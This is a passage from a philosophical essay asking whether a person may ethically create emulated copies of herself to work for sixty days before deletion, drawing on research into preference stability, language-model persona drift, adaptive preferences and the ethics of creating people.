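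Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better. Neither did surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand, though the evidence on this is mixed. In *I Wish I Knew*, which covers older couples, these conversations seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies about patients with impaired minds and gives a median accuracy of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%. In one of those studies, from 1994, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes did predict them better.

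Most of these errors probably come from not knowing the patient's mind, which is not Ana's difficulty with a new copy, so the figures are weaker evidence against substituted judgment in her case. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that nobody can find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so researchers compare the surrogate's guess with what the patient says beforehand, while well enough to answer a survey. The studies therefore don't test what Ana wants to know, which is whether her answer now predicts the answer of someone who starts out just like her and then goes through sixty days of work.

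The better comparison is therefore with people's consistency over time. If a patient often gives a different answer when researchers ask again, even a surrogate who had read her mind perfectly the first time, or a perfect copy made then, would often be wrong the second time.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that recorded the same people's preferences about end-of-life treatment more than once. Of the 59 studies, 24 had enough data to calculate the share of preferences that stayed the same, and that share was above 70% in 17 of them. The studies measured stability too differently to be combined into one estimate. Refusals of treatment tended to be more stable than requests for it. If the same is true of decisions about work, Ana should trust her copy's initial agreement a little less than she would have trusted a refusal.

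*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a later review, is less encouraging. It covers 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients, and in 10 of them at least half of the patients changed their minds. But the reviewers counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if the patient later changed back, so patients who were asked more often had more chances to be counted as unstable. Among the better studies, the share who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. The length of follow-up made no clear difference, but patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis seemed to matter.

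Individual studies fit this picture. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues) compared older Americans' answers from 2012 and 2018. In both years, 86% gave the same answer about whether they would want life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled, and 76% gave the same answer about severe pain. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues) followed 104 people for up to three months and asked whether they preferred care that would prolong life or care that would keep them comfortable. After one month, 81% gave the same answer, and 68% did so throughout the study. The cancer patients' answers changed about as much in a few weeks as those of older people in general did in six years. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that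 what happens to people matters more than how much time passes. This is a problem for Ana, because a lot will happen to her copy.

In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older patients three times over 24 weeks how important six things were to them. At least 80% of the patients gave stable ratings for five of these, including comfort and independence, but only 61% did for the sixth, extending life. A copy's attitude to its own deletion may be similarly unstable, even if its devotion to the cause isn't.

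Copying would allow a test that medicine cannot run. Ana could write down her predictions for day thirty-seven, wait, and ask the copy.

### Whether people see change coming

Ana may still feel sure that the copy will not change much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages underestimate how much they themselves will change. In six studies with more than 19,000 people, they asked some how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They then compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. People predicted less change than others remembered in personality, in likes and dislikes, and in the importance of ten core values, which 2,717 people rated.

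The older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed, so the psychologists checked their personality results against a separate survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about nine years apart. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the survey's two sets of scores agreed at 0.52. In the psychologists' own sample, the figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore seemed to remember their past change accurately but to predict too little future change. In another study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see a concert next week by the band that had been their favourite ten years ago.

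Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the psychologists never followed anyone to see whether a prediction came true, and that the separate survey used a different personality test. Predicting no change may also be the best guess for someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction. The concert comparison is also flawed because fans of ten years ago have since heard the band's later albums.

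In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, Harris and Busseri (2019) checked Americans' predictions by comparing how satisfied they expected to be in ten years with how satisfied the same people said they were nine years later. They concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change. In a reply, *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

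The general idea has some newer support. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The participants rated personality as changing less than almost everything else. But data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that average personality scores change about as much as income, health and life satisfaction, and often more. The 887 Americans were judging people in general, though, and people can misjudge change in general but still predict their own lives well.

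All this research covers periods of years or decades, so it bears more on a copy that may spend years paying off its starting debt, like that of Hanson's lawyer, than on one that lives for sixty days. Ana's case is closer to the cancer patients'. Still, her confidence that the copy will stay the same is weak evidence that it will.

### Instances of one language model

Running one language model several times is the closest anyone can come today to copying a mind. Every instance has the same trained network and differs only in its *context*, the text it has read and written so far. Researchers call a model's gradual move away from the character its developers gave it *persona drift*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that an earlier experiment found clear drift within eight rounds when an older model talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*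 (2026) discusses one explanation, which is that the opening instructions make up a shrinking share of what the model attends to as a conversation grows.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used copying to measure drift. They collected 57 real sessions of people coding with an AI, some thousands of steps long. At chosen points they copied the context, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same model the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner.

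In 17 of the 23 models tested on one long session, real work lowered the score by at least 0.30 points compared with filler. A model that normally said it had no preferences might now pick Python and explain why. The change often appeared by the first measurement and then stayed about the same. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the cause seemed to be real work in general more than any particular history. A short reminder of how the assistant should behave largely reversed the shift.

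The topic matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during conversations and found that they drifted only slightly in coding and writing, but much further when a user was working through emotional troubles or discussing whether AI is self-aware. If people are at all similar, sixty days of contracts might change Ana's copy less than one long conversation about what it is.

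Other experiments change a model's experiences but not its assigned character. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models' personality scores are stable under neutral conditions, and measures how the scores change after prompts that describe life events. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave an agent with an ordinary character the memories of an agent with an authoritarian one. Its personality scores fell between those of the two agents, and the reverse swap had a similar result. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes shifts that happen because somebody argues with the model from shifts that happen while it is doing research or just reading, which is all that Ana's copy does.

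These experiments show that models that start out identical may not give identical answers for long, and that much of the change can come at the beginning. But none of the experiments measured consent, and Ding and colleagues say they do not assume that a model has a lasting identity. A change in how a chatbot talks about Python may have nothing to do with its values.

### How agreement wears away

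Suppose Ana takes on a bigger job and makes a hundred copies, each with its own sixty days of documents. All of them agree on the first morning, but each day 1% of those still willing change their minds. The share that still agrees after *n* days is 0.99ⁿ. That is 95% after five days and 55% after sixty, even though the daily change is too small for Ana to notice in any one copy.

The 1% is invented but plausible. If the 19% of cancer patients who changed in their first month had done so at an even rate, about 0.7% would have changed each day, which would leave 66% unchanged after sixty days. But 68% held steady throughout a follow-up that lasted three months for some of them, so the changes may have come faster at the start.

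Ana can truthfully tell the client on the first day that all her copies consent, but on the last day 45 of them no longer do.

### Deleting copies before they change

As a remedy, Shulman mentions having copies consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values diverge, so that fresh copies can replace them. He is thinking of copies who work as police, officials and treaty inspectors, whose employers need to know that the millionth copy will be as loyal as the first. Before using a saved state, the employers could test copies of it in staged situations to learn exactly what its loyalties are.

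Ana could replace her single copy with a series of twelve that work for five days each. Whether they would all stay willing depends on when copies tend to change their minds. The table uses three invented patterns to show the chance that no copy withdraws before the sixty days of work are finished, assuming each copy decides independently of the others.

| Daily risk that a willing copy withdraws | One copy for 60 days | Twelve copies for 5 days each |
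|---|---|---|
| 1% every day | 55% | 55% |
| 0.03% on day 1, rising by 0.03 points a day to 1.8% on day 60 | 58% | 95% |
| 5% on day 1, then 0.5% a day | 71% | 42% |

With a steady risk, replacement achieves nothing. Each of the twelve copies has a 95% chance of still agreeing when its term ends, compared with 55% for a single copy that is never replaced, but the chance that at least one of the twelve withdraws is still 45%. Replacement helps a lot if exhaustion builds up over weeks, as in the second row. In the third row, the hard part is the first day, when the copy finds out what it is, and with replacement twelve copies go through that day instead of one.

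But copies from the same saved state would not really decide independently. If their first mornings were so alike that all twelve gave the same answer, the 42% would rise to about 75%, because if one copy got through its first morning, they all would. Ding and colleagues' early shifts look more like the third row, while ordinary experience of overwork suggests the second.

Fresh copies also lack what earlier copies learned. If each needs a day to learn the case, a five-day copy does only four days of useful work, and Ana needs fifteen copies instead of twelve to match the work of one long-running copy. Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after a worker has learned the task and making later copies from that. But a snapshot taken on day five would also preserve any other changes the worker underwent during those five days.

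The copies bear the greater burden. In the earlier worked example, deletion accounted for 22 of the 30 units of hardship and the sixty days of work for only 8. If twelve copies work five days each, they share the 8 units from the work, but each faces its own deletion, so together they bear 8 + (12 × 22) = 272 units. Each copy bears almost 23 units for a twelfth of the donation. Unless it cares as little about deletion as Shulman's superorganisms do, it has more reason to refuse than the sixty-day copy had.

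Deleting the copy on day five helps Ana, because she doesn't have to justify what it would have gone through by day thirty-seven. It also spares the copy the worst of the exhaustion. But deletion seems to work partly because it removes copies before they can object, so the lack of objections doesn't show that a copy left running longer would have none.

Deleting copies on a schedule also prevents changes of judgment, along with the changes of values that Shulman wants to prevent. If a copy would not have understood what the client was hiding until day twelve, then twelve five-day copies may get through the whole pile without any of them putting the evidence together, and Ana will never hear the objection that would have convinced her too.

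### Asking again

Ana could keep the short terms and drop the deletion. Each copy would agree to five days, then choose to sign on for five more or retire. This works only if the copy would be willing to live in retirement, since otherwise Ana is asking for its agreement under threat twelve times instead of once. Retirement could be affordable. Hanson assumed that running an emulation would cost a dollar a year, so twelve retired copies would cost $12 a year, although they might live for a very long time and the real price could be quite different.

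Asking every morning takes even less time. Ten minutes on each of sixty mornings comes to ten hours, or 0.7% of the copy's life, and at a thousand times human speed the client would wait an extra 36 seconds. Ana would learn of a change of mind within a day. She would also hear some refusals that don't last, given how much change Murali and colleagues found among patients whom researchers asked often. She could give the copy the day off after each no and ask again the next morning, as a considerate employer would with a worker having a bad morning, so long as she doesn't keep asking until she gets the answer she wants.

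If Ana asks the copy each day whether it will continue, she still decides when it can withdraw. With a right to stop, the copy can quit working at any hour without waiting for her to ask, and she has to let it. In the example with a 1% daily loss, if copies that withdraw simply stop, the hundred copies complete about 4,480 of the 6,000 days of work that Ana had planned. She needs about 134 copies to finish the job, a third more than planned, and has to pay for the extra copies out of the fee. The deadline is hardly at risk, because a replacement can start within moments.

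A right to stop working is of limited use to a copy that will be deleted anyway. If the copies can also refuse deletion, Ana can no longer count on them being gone when the review ends. Some that worked willingly for all sixty days may decide on the last evening that they want to keep running. Before making the first copy, she has to set aside enough of the fee to keep all of them running, since she cannot know how many will refuse.

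## What the copy's later approval shows

Some copies may never ask to stop. On day forty, Ana asks hers how it is doing. It answers that the work is dull but bearable, and that it is proud of the donation and glad she created it. This approval comes too late to be the permission she acted on, but she may still feel that it proves her right, because the copy bore the burden and has no complaint.

### Being glad that someone made you

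In *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, the philosopher R. M. Hare (1975) based a moral argument on this kind of gladness. The Golden Rule is that we should treat others as we wish them to treat us. Hare extended it to how we wish people had treated us in the past, since he thought a change of tense makes no moral difference, and then to what people actually did to us, if we are glad they did it. Most of us are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth. He concluded that, other things being equal, we should not end a pregnancy that would produce someone who will be glad to be alive.

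Hare considered a case close to copying, in which people could produce full-grown adults instantly by waving a wand. He argued that they would still have reason to stop at some point, because the burden each new person placed on others would eventually exceed what that person gained.

Other things are also unequal when a couple will have only one more child, and a child conceived later would have a much happier life than the present fetus. Hare's method is to imagine living as each possible child in turn. You would then live only one of the two lives, the happy one if the couple ends the pregnancy or the hard one if they continue it, so you would choose the happy one.

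This method does not support Ana's plan. She could make a copy that retires after sixty days of work instead of one that then faces deletion. Anyone who had to take a turn as each would want her to make the one that retires. Its retirement would barely reduce the donation if it cost the dollar a year that Hanson assumed. The copy's gladness may give Ana a reason to make a copy, but not to choose the worse terms.

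### Whether the copy can waive its complaint

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses a girl who has a child at fourteen and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. Parfit recalls that when a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. His mother had been fourteen when he was born. His early years had been hard, but his life was now well worth living, and he resented the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never existed.

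One might object that his mother violated his right to a good start. Parfit thinks the man could answer, "I waive this right", because he is glad about what she did. Similarly, someone who proposes marriage is glad to be accepted, and so waives his right to privacy towards the person who accepts. Parfit still believes the mother should have waited, but only because she could then have given some other child a better start.

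If gladness can waive a right after the fact, Ana's copy could release her from its complaint on day forty. But unlike the man's mother, who could not have given *him* a better start, Ana could have started this very copy, from the same file and at the same moment, with savings and somewhere to retire to. She can still change its terms now. "Otherwise you would not exist" may answer a complaint about being made, but not one about the sixty days or the deletion. Those terms can be unfair even if Ana would never have made the copy on better ones, just as a wage can be unfair even if the employer would have hired nobody at a fair wage.

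A waiver also covers only the person who gives it. Parfit makes this point about a policy of using up resources, which leaves later generations worse off but also affects which people are born. Some of those people might waive any right to a better life, but we cannot assume that all of them would. If 55 of Ana's hundred copies are glad on the last day, they cannot waive anything for the other 45.

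In *Persons in Prospect*, the philosopher David Velleman thinks that even those who are glad may keep their complaint. The fourteen-year-old's son can be glad that he was born and still blame his mother for having a child when she did. Velleman's explanation is that she can think of him as "the child she had at fourteen", whom she should not have had, or as "this child", whom she has held and knows, and whom she loves and would not wish away. He can have the same mixed feelings about himself. Both attitudes can remain because nobody has a decision left to make. When his mother did have to decide, there was no particular child for her to love, so she had only the reason to wait.

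Parfit judges whether a life is worth living partly by whether the person would regret having been born. Velleman finds it rather cruel to rely on this test, since almost everyone becomes attached to their own existence. He thinks we should not create people whose self-attachment leaves them no choice but to be grateful for the lives we gave them. Ana's copy has this attachment from the start, because it inherits her love of herself, now directed at the copy. It would probably be glad to exist on almost any terms she chose, so its gladness is poor evidence that she chose good ones.

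Velleman also distinguishes a reason to go on living from a reason to be glad that one's life began. Someone halfway through a project may badly want to finish it, but if he had never existed, he would have had no project to leave unfinished. By day forty, Ana's copy has read two-thirds of the documents and may want to finish the review. That desire is a reason to let the copy continue, but it doesn't show that the copy approves of Ana having made it for this purpose.

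### "I'll be glad I did it"

Ana might have predicted that the copy would be glad and treated this as a reason to go ahead. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) examines when such predictions are good reasons. In one example, she has to choose between spending the evening on a philosophy paper and going to the cinema. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work, which seems sensible.

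Suppose that parents can give their deaf baby an implant that would let him hear. They know that if they refuse, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose friendships and character owe a lot to his deafness. They will love him as he is, and both they and he will be glad they refused. The same reasoning implies that they should refuse. Parfit's fourteen-year-old could likewise predict that she will adore her child and be glad she did not wait. Harman thinks the reasoning fails in both cases, although the later gladness would be reasonable.

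All three people seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be at least as well informed and as good at judging what matters as you are now, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because the truth stays the same, so you should trust a better-informed future self as you would an expert. But preferences can reasonably depend on whom you love, and that changes. After the birth, the girl's love for her son makes it reasonable for her to prefer a life with him in it, even if waiting would have been better. She doesn't have that reason before she conceives, because she doesn't yet love him.

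The same reasoning can also support opposite choices. If the girl waits and has a son called Tommy in her twenties, she will be glad she waited, because otherwise she would never have had him. Choosing whatever will make her gladdest would not help. Harman imagines a woman called Mary who is barely coping with four children and knows that a fifth would make the whole family worse off. Mary will love the fifth child and be intensely glad if she has it, but will feel only the milder satisfaction of having been prudent if she doesn't. Harman still thinks she should not have it.

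Harman's verdict on the implant is controversial, as she acknowledges, because it assumes that being deaf is worse overall than hearing, which many deaf people reject. The girl's case does not depend on that assumption, and it alone casts doubt on the principle.

The cinema reasoning works because working is the better choice, which explains both why Harman should work and why she will be glad she did. Gladness is therefore some evidence of a good choice unless something breaks this connection. She lists several things that do, including misleading evidence, attachment to someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

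Ana therefore needs to know *why* her copy is glad. If it is glad because the donation will do a lot of good, that good was already a reason for the plan when she took the job. If it is glad because it would otherwise never have met Teo, the paralegal, it is like the girl with her son. Its gladness is reasonable, but Ana could not have used it as a reason beforehand. If it is glad because forty days of following instructions have taught it to admire obedience, it is like another of Harman's examples, someone who joins the army reserves and comes to value the respect for authority that the army instils.

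The date of the copy's approval matters too. Harman discusses Parfit's example of a patient who wakes up in hospital unsure whether he had a very painful operation yesterday or will have a less painful one today. He hopes he had the very painful one yesterday, although in advance he would have chosen the less painful one. People generally mind past pain less than future pain, and Harman thinks this may be reasonable. By day fifty-nine, almost all the tedium is behind Ana's copy, so it may be more at peace with the work than it was on day two. This effect does not reconcile it to deletion, which is still to come.

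Before making a second copy, Ana could ask the first what the work was like. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) defends relying on testimony about parenthood. She also considers the objection that this testimony is unreliable because parents' answers reflect their gladness that their children exist. Ana can reduce the same risk by asking the first copy whether she should put another through the sixty days, instead of asking whether it is glad to have been made.

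### Sour grapes

Attachment can make someone glad about a bad choice, and so can a lack of alternatives. In an old fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the fable to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Such preferences are a problem for anyone who judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. Keeping the fox away from the grapes frustrates none of his wants, but that can hardly justify it, since he stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them.

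The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to severe deprivation. As Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen argued that someone who is hungry, homeless and ill may still report being satisfied after learning to want little and "take pleasure in small mercies". He therefore thought happiness was a poor measure of how well people's lives were going. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed the capabilities, or real opportunities, that everyone should have. She thought injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit may have distorted the preferences of people who do not want them.

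Researchers disagree about how common this is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a survey of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But David Clark reviewed evidence from poorer countries and found only limited support for the idea that people adapt to deprivation.

Ana's copy has strong reasons to adapt its preferences to its situation, since it has no savings, no other employer and a fixed end date. Suppose that in its first week it missed swimming and twice asked Ana for a simulated pool, which she refused because of the deadline. By day forty, it says it never much cared for swimming, while Ana still swims three times a week. Unlike the fox, which had no counterpart who could reach the grapes, the copy can be compared with Ana, who started with the same tastes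 and kept her access to the pool. The difference between them is a good reason to ask whether the copy has adapted, though it doesn't prove that it has.

### Khader's warning

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks outsiders often find adaptive preferences where there are none. As Robeyns quotes her, Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and we do not think they would have formed it in better conditions. Unlike Elster, she does not require it to be irrational or unconscious. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three mistakes she warns against, all of which could arise with Ana's copy.

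Observers may treat a choice between bad options as a sign of what someone really wants. If the copy agrees to the review because the alternative is immediate deletion, it may like the work no more than Ana would. Observers may also overlook a trade-off. In Khader's example, a woman risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband because she could lose her income and her safety if she refused. That does not mean she cares little about her health. Similarly, a copy that gives up its rest hour to write to Teo may still want the rest. Finally, observers may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. An emulation might be content without meals or weather, and a human who pitied it for lacking them could be projecting human needs onto it.

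The reviewer asks why anyone would call a preference adaptive when the only thing wrong is the person's circumstances. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* similarly argues that forced trade-offs should not count as adaptive preferences. Its example is a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees marriage to a man with a steady income as the only way to keep the girl alive.

This dispute is partly about words, but it matters for Ana. Even if the copy's preferences have not adapted, its acceptance could still reflect its lack of options, because it may have sensibly concluded that complaining would not help.

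### Three kinds of approval

On the first morning, Ana hears *inherited approval* from the copy. It still holds the opinion she formed when she took the job, for the same reasons. She had a home, savings and other clients when she formed that opinion, so the copy's poverty cannot have caused it. But because the opinion was already hers, the copy's agreement adds little to her own judgement. She learns something new only if the copy still approves after grasping that it will be the one doing the work.

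*Approval formed under hardship* is newer and in one respect better informed, because by day forty the copy knows what the work is like. But Ana can't easily tell contentment from resignation. Suppose that, of a hundred copies with no way out, sixty would stay if they had one and forty would leave. Nine in ten of the sixty say they are glad. If seven in ten of the forty also say so, Ana hears 82 glad answers, 28 of them from copies that would leave if they could. The chance that a glad copy would stay is 66%, hardly more than the 60% she could have assumed without asking. If only one in ten of the forty say they are glad, the chance is 93%. A glad answer is therefore stronger evidence when an unwilling copy could easily have given a different one.

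*Approval that persists after a real offer to leave* is much stronger evidence. The offer is real only if someone has already set aside the money for the copy's retirement, the copy knows this, and the copy can accept without losing touch with Teo. If it then chooses to stay, Ana has its actual consent to the remaining work, though not to the thirty-nine days before she asked.

The offer can be less free than it looks. If Ana will start a replacement as soon as this copy leaves, the copy may stay to spare the replacement. Staying for that reason would be generous, but it would not show that the copy thinks the work is acceptable. Ana could avoid this problem by promising to finish the review herself.

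### Taking the copy at its word

A defender could reply that everyone's preferences adapt to what is available to them. A violinist who fails to get into an orchestra may come to love teaching, and nobody tells her that this love is false. If a preference counted only when its holder could have had anything else, nobody's preferences would count. It also seems insulting to tell the copy that it is wrong about what it wants, especially when Ana's defence relies entirely on what the copy values.

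This reply is right about how to treat the copy from now on. If it wants to finish the review, Ana should not force it to retire for its own good. But the copy's opinion does not settle whether Ana acted rightly in making it work under these conditions. A borrower may be grateful for a loan at 400% interest because nobody else would lend to her. We can respect her decision to take it and still think badly of the lender.

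Even a preference that someone adjusts deliberately may do little to excuse the person who limited their options. Elster contrasts sour grapes with *character planning*, in which people recognise their limits and consciously shape their wants to fit. On its second day, Ana's copy might decide that, since it has only sixty days, it will learn to enjoy the language of contracts. That is not irrational, and it may well make the copy happier. A prisoner who takes up chess is also using his time well, but his enjoyment does not show that he deserved his sentence.

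Khader's approach avoids much of the insult. She wants outsiders to discuss with people what a good life would be for them and how to remove the obstacles to it. When someone is making a reasonable choice in bad conditions, she would change the conditions and leave the person's preferences alone. Aid workers often lack the power to change those conditions, but Ana set the copy's conditions herself, so she can improve them and then see whether it still approves.

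### Testing whether approval is adaptive

One possible test is whether the copy endorses its own preference. In Enoch's discussion of the transfusion, a patient's fear of needles mattered less because he wished he did not have it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, describes a case from Marilyn Friedman that makes this test look unreliable. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Under this test, her wish to be obedient would count for more, although her reluctance to wash the dishes may be more independent. Ana's copy might similarly long for a rest and feel ashamed of it, because it inherited her dread of disappointing clients. Its shame would not show that the longing deserves less weight.

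Colburn instead looks at what explains the preference. On his account, adaptive preferences depend on a *covert influence*, an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. Simply being unaware of the explanation is not enough, since many harmless preferences form unconsciously, such as the desire to sleep at the end of the day. The fox, however, could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he saw that he believed it only because they were out of reach. Ana could show the copy its two requests for a pool and ask whether it lost interest in swimming because she refused. If it starts to miss swimming again, she has found an adaptive preference.

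If it doesn't, the result is less clear. The copy might have changed its mind for some other reason, or it might prefer not to reopen a painful subject while it still cannot have a pool. Ana should therefore let it swim before she asks. If the copy deliberately stopped wanting a pool, it would pass Colburn's test, even though it had to do so because Ana refused it one.

A more promising test is whether approval survives better options, but there are two versions of it. Khader, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks whether people might change a preference after thinking it over and experiencing better conditions. In Robeyns's account, the test is whether they would have formed the preference in better conditions to begin with. The two versions can give different results. After forty days at a desk, the copy might find retirement frightening and turn it down, as some long-term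 prisoners dread release, even though it would never have chosen the desk if it had begun with savings. A week's trial of retirement, with the right to come back, would be fairer than a single offer.

For the other version, Ana could start several more copies from the same saved state, give them savings and a choice of work, and offer them the review after forty days. If nearly all of them refuse it while the copies at the desks say they are content, the lack of options probably explains the contentment. The extra copies would be people too, and Ana would have to support them after the experiment. The comparison also wouldn't reveal any preference trained into Ana before the copying, because every copy would start with it.

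## Selecting or shaping originals whose copies will agree

A copier who wants willing workers can choose an original who already accepts the terms, or change the original's mind before copying. Either is faster and more reliable than waiting for copies to adjust to hardship and become content. The copies wake up with the original's values and agree to all the terms, so the first three steps of Ana's defence hold. Premise 4 remains in doubt, because agreement that someone arranged in advance may not excuse the burden.

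### Choosing whom to copy

In Hanson's 1994 article, falling wages bring about this selection without anyone having to plan it. Suppose that four emulated lawyers would copy themselves only if the copies could earn at least $1,000, $100, $10 and $2 a year respectively, and that running a copy costs $1. As copying lowers pay, the first lawyer stops making copies below $1,000, the second below $100 and the third below $10, until most lawyers are copies of the fourth. The other three are now a tiny minority, although nobody's values have changed.

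Hanson expected the same process to favour a relaxed attitude to deletion. He imagined a venture that could pay off well but would probably leave the copy without money to keep its hardware. Many people would turn this down because they dread death. Those who took deletion lightly would accept and would leave more copies.

Investors could speed this up. They would want to recover the money they lent to create copies, so Hanson thought they would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Someone with extreme values, like Shulman's soldier, already accepts the terms, but someone with pliable values will come to accept whatever terms are offered, so their agreement reflects the offer more than what they care about.

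The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson underestimates how far selection would go. In a 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, he notes that Hanson predicts emulations' behavior from typical human behavior, but also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Caplan asks why they would not pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He finds this reassuring, because such emulations would pose no threat to humans.

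Caplan also asks why the owners of emulations would not simply threaten them with pain or sudden death. Hanson had argued that pain must be a poor way to motivate skilled workers, since employers rarely use it. Caplan answers that employers don't use it because free workers would quit, and that fear of execution worked well on Stalin's nuclear scientists. Docility and fear can look the same from outside, so a client who visits an office of uncomplaining copies cannot tell which one keeps them working.

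In the 2007 debate between Hanson and Hughes, Hughes called Hanson's scenario a radical form of Social Darwinism. He said it would weed out emulations who might want a union or a minimum wage and leave "diligent subsistence drones". Employers already like workers who put in long hours, stay loyal and never organise, so Hughes expected employers to use any drug or implant that produced more of them. He proposed limiting the working week to fifty hours, banning loyalty drugs and chips, and requiring emulations to spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves. The limit on hours would also make selection less profitable, since an employer gains little from finding someone willing to work all 168 hours in a week if nobody may work more than fifty.

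Hanson replied that his article was mainly a forecast. He doubted that any law could hold wages above about ten times their unregulated level, because higher wages would increase the reward for evading it. He also pointed out that much higher wages would prevent most emulations from existing, and he thought it good to create someone whose life is worth living. That may be a reason to make more copies, but it does not show that they should be copies of the most docile person available.

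Selection can also fail when few people would accept the hardship if they knew what it was like, because others who wrongly say yes may outnumber them. Suppose a company describes Ana's sixty days to 10,000 people, only ten of whom would still accept if they knew what it was like. All ten say yes, but so do 1% of the others, about a hundred people, because they misjudge themselves or want to please the interviewer. If the company picks one of these 110 at random, there is a 91% chance that it picks someone who would not accept if they knew. An employer who misjudges one applicant ends up with one unhappy worker, but this company may have made a million copies before it discovers its mistake. It could avoid many such mistakes by making one copy first and asking it on day thirty whether it still accepts.

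Suppose the company does find one of the ten. Her agreement is informed, and nobody has tampered with her mind. If she makes a single copy, the copy seems to have no more grounds for complaint than any other volunteer, as long as it can still refuse. Bostrom and Shulman worry about what happens when there is market demand for such people. They doubt that informed consent protects even AIs as capable as a human adult, partly because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself until it formed a huge, exploited underclass.

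They do not explain why the number of copies should matter if every copy consents, but one reason is that reluctant people normally protect compliant ones. An employer whose terms appeal to one person in a thousand cannot staff a large business, so it has to improve them until more people accept, and the compliant worker gets the better terms too. Copying the one who accepts removes this pressure. It also harms people who never agreed, such as the other three lawyers, who must accept the same terms as the fourth or lose their work.

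Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A million votes from copies of one person are poor evidence of what the public wants. Similarly, a million workers accepting their conditions is usually a sign that the conditions are tolerable, but if the workers are all copies of one person, it may show only that the company searched long enough for someone who would accept them.

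### Changing a mind before copying it

If no suitable person volunteers, a copier could try to make one. Hanson mentions drugs and even torture as crude ways to change an emulation's values, but he does not advocate them and suspects they are unnecessary because people already vary enough. Shulman describes a more systematic method, in which a group tries different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, uses the most successful copies as the starting point for the next generation, and deletes the rest. He thinks the group could use such experiments to make its members more willing to sacrifice themselves.

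Shulman gives a kinder reason for making copies care about one another. If someone is about to become two people and cares equally about both, her wishes are most likely to come true if the two also care equally about each other.

But this change would not give Ana a willing copy. In the earlier example, the job was worth 10 to the cause, and the hardship counted as 30 for whoever bore it, with 8 for the work and 22 for deletion. The table shows how different changes would affect the copy's decision.

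| Change to the copy | The copy's sum | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 30 = −20 | No |
| It minds other people's hardship as much as its own | 10 − 30 = −20 | No |
| It finds the work no hardship at all | 10 − 22 = −12 | No |
| It cares four times as much about the cause | 40 − 30 = +10 | Yes |
| It gives its own hardship a fifth of the weight | 10 − 6 = +4 | Yes |

The second row shows Shulman's change. If one of two copies had to do the job, equal concern would make each willing to take a turn, but both would still prefer that nobody did it. The third row is the most considerate change because it improves the copy's life, and it fails only because the copy still faces deletion. In the last row, the copy reaches exactly the same total as Ana did when she took the job. The copy now cares as little about its suffering as Ana does, but it suffers as much as before.

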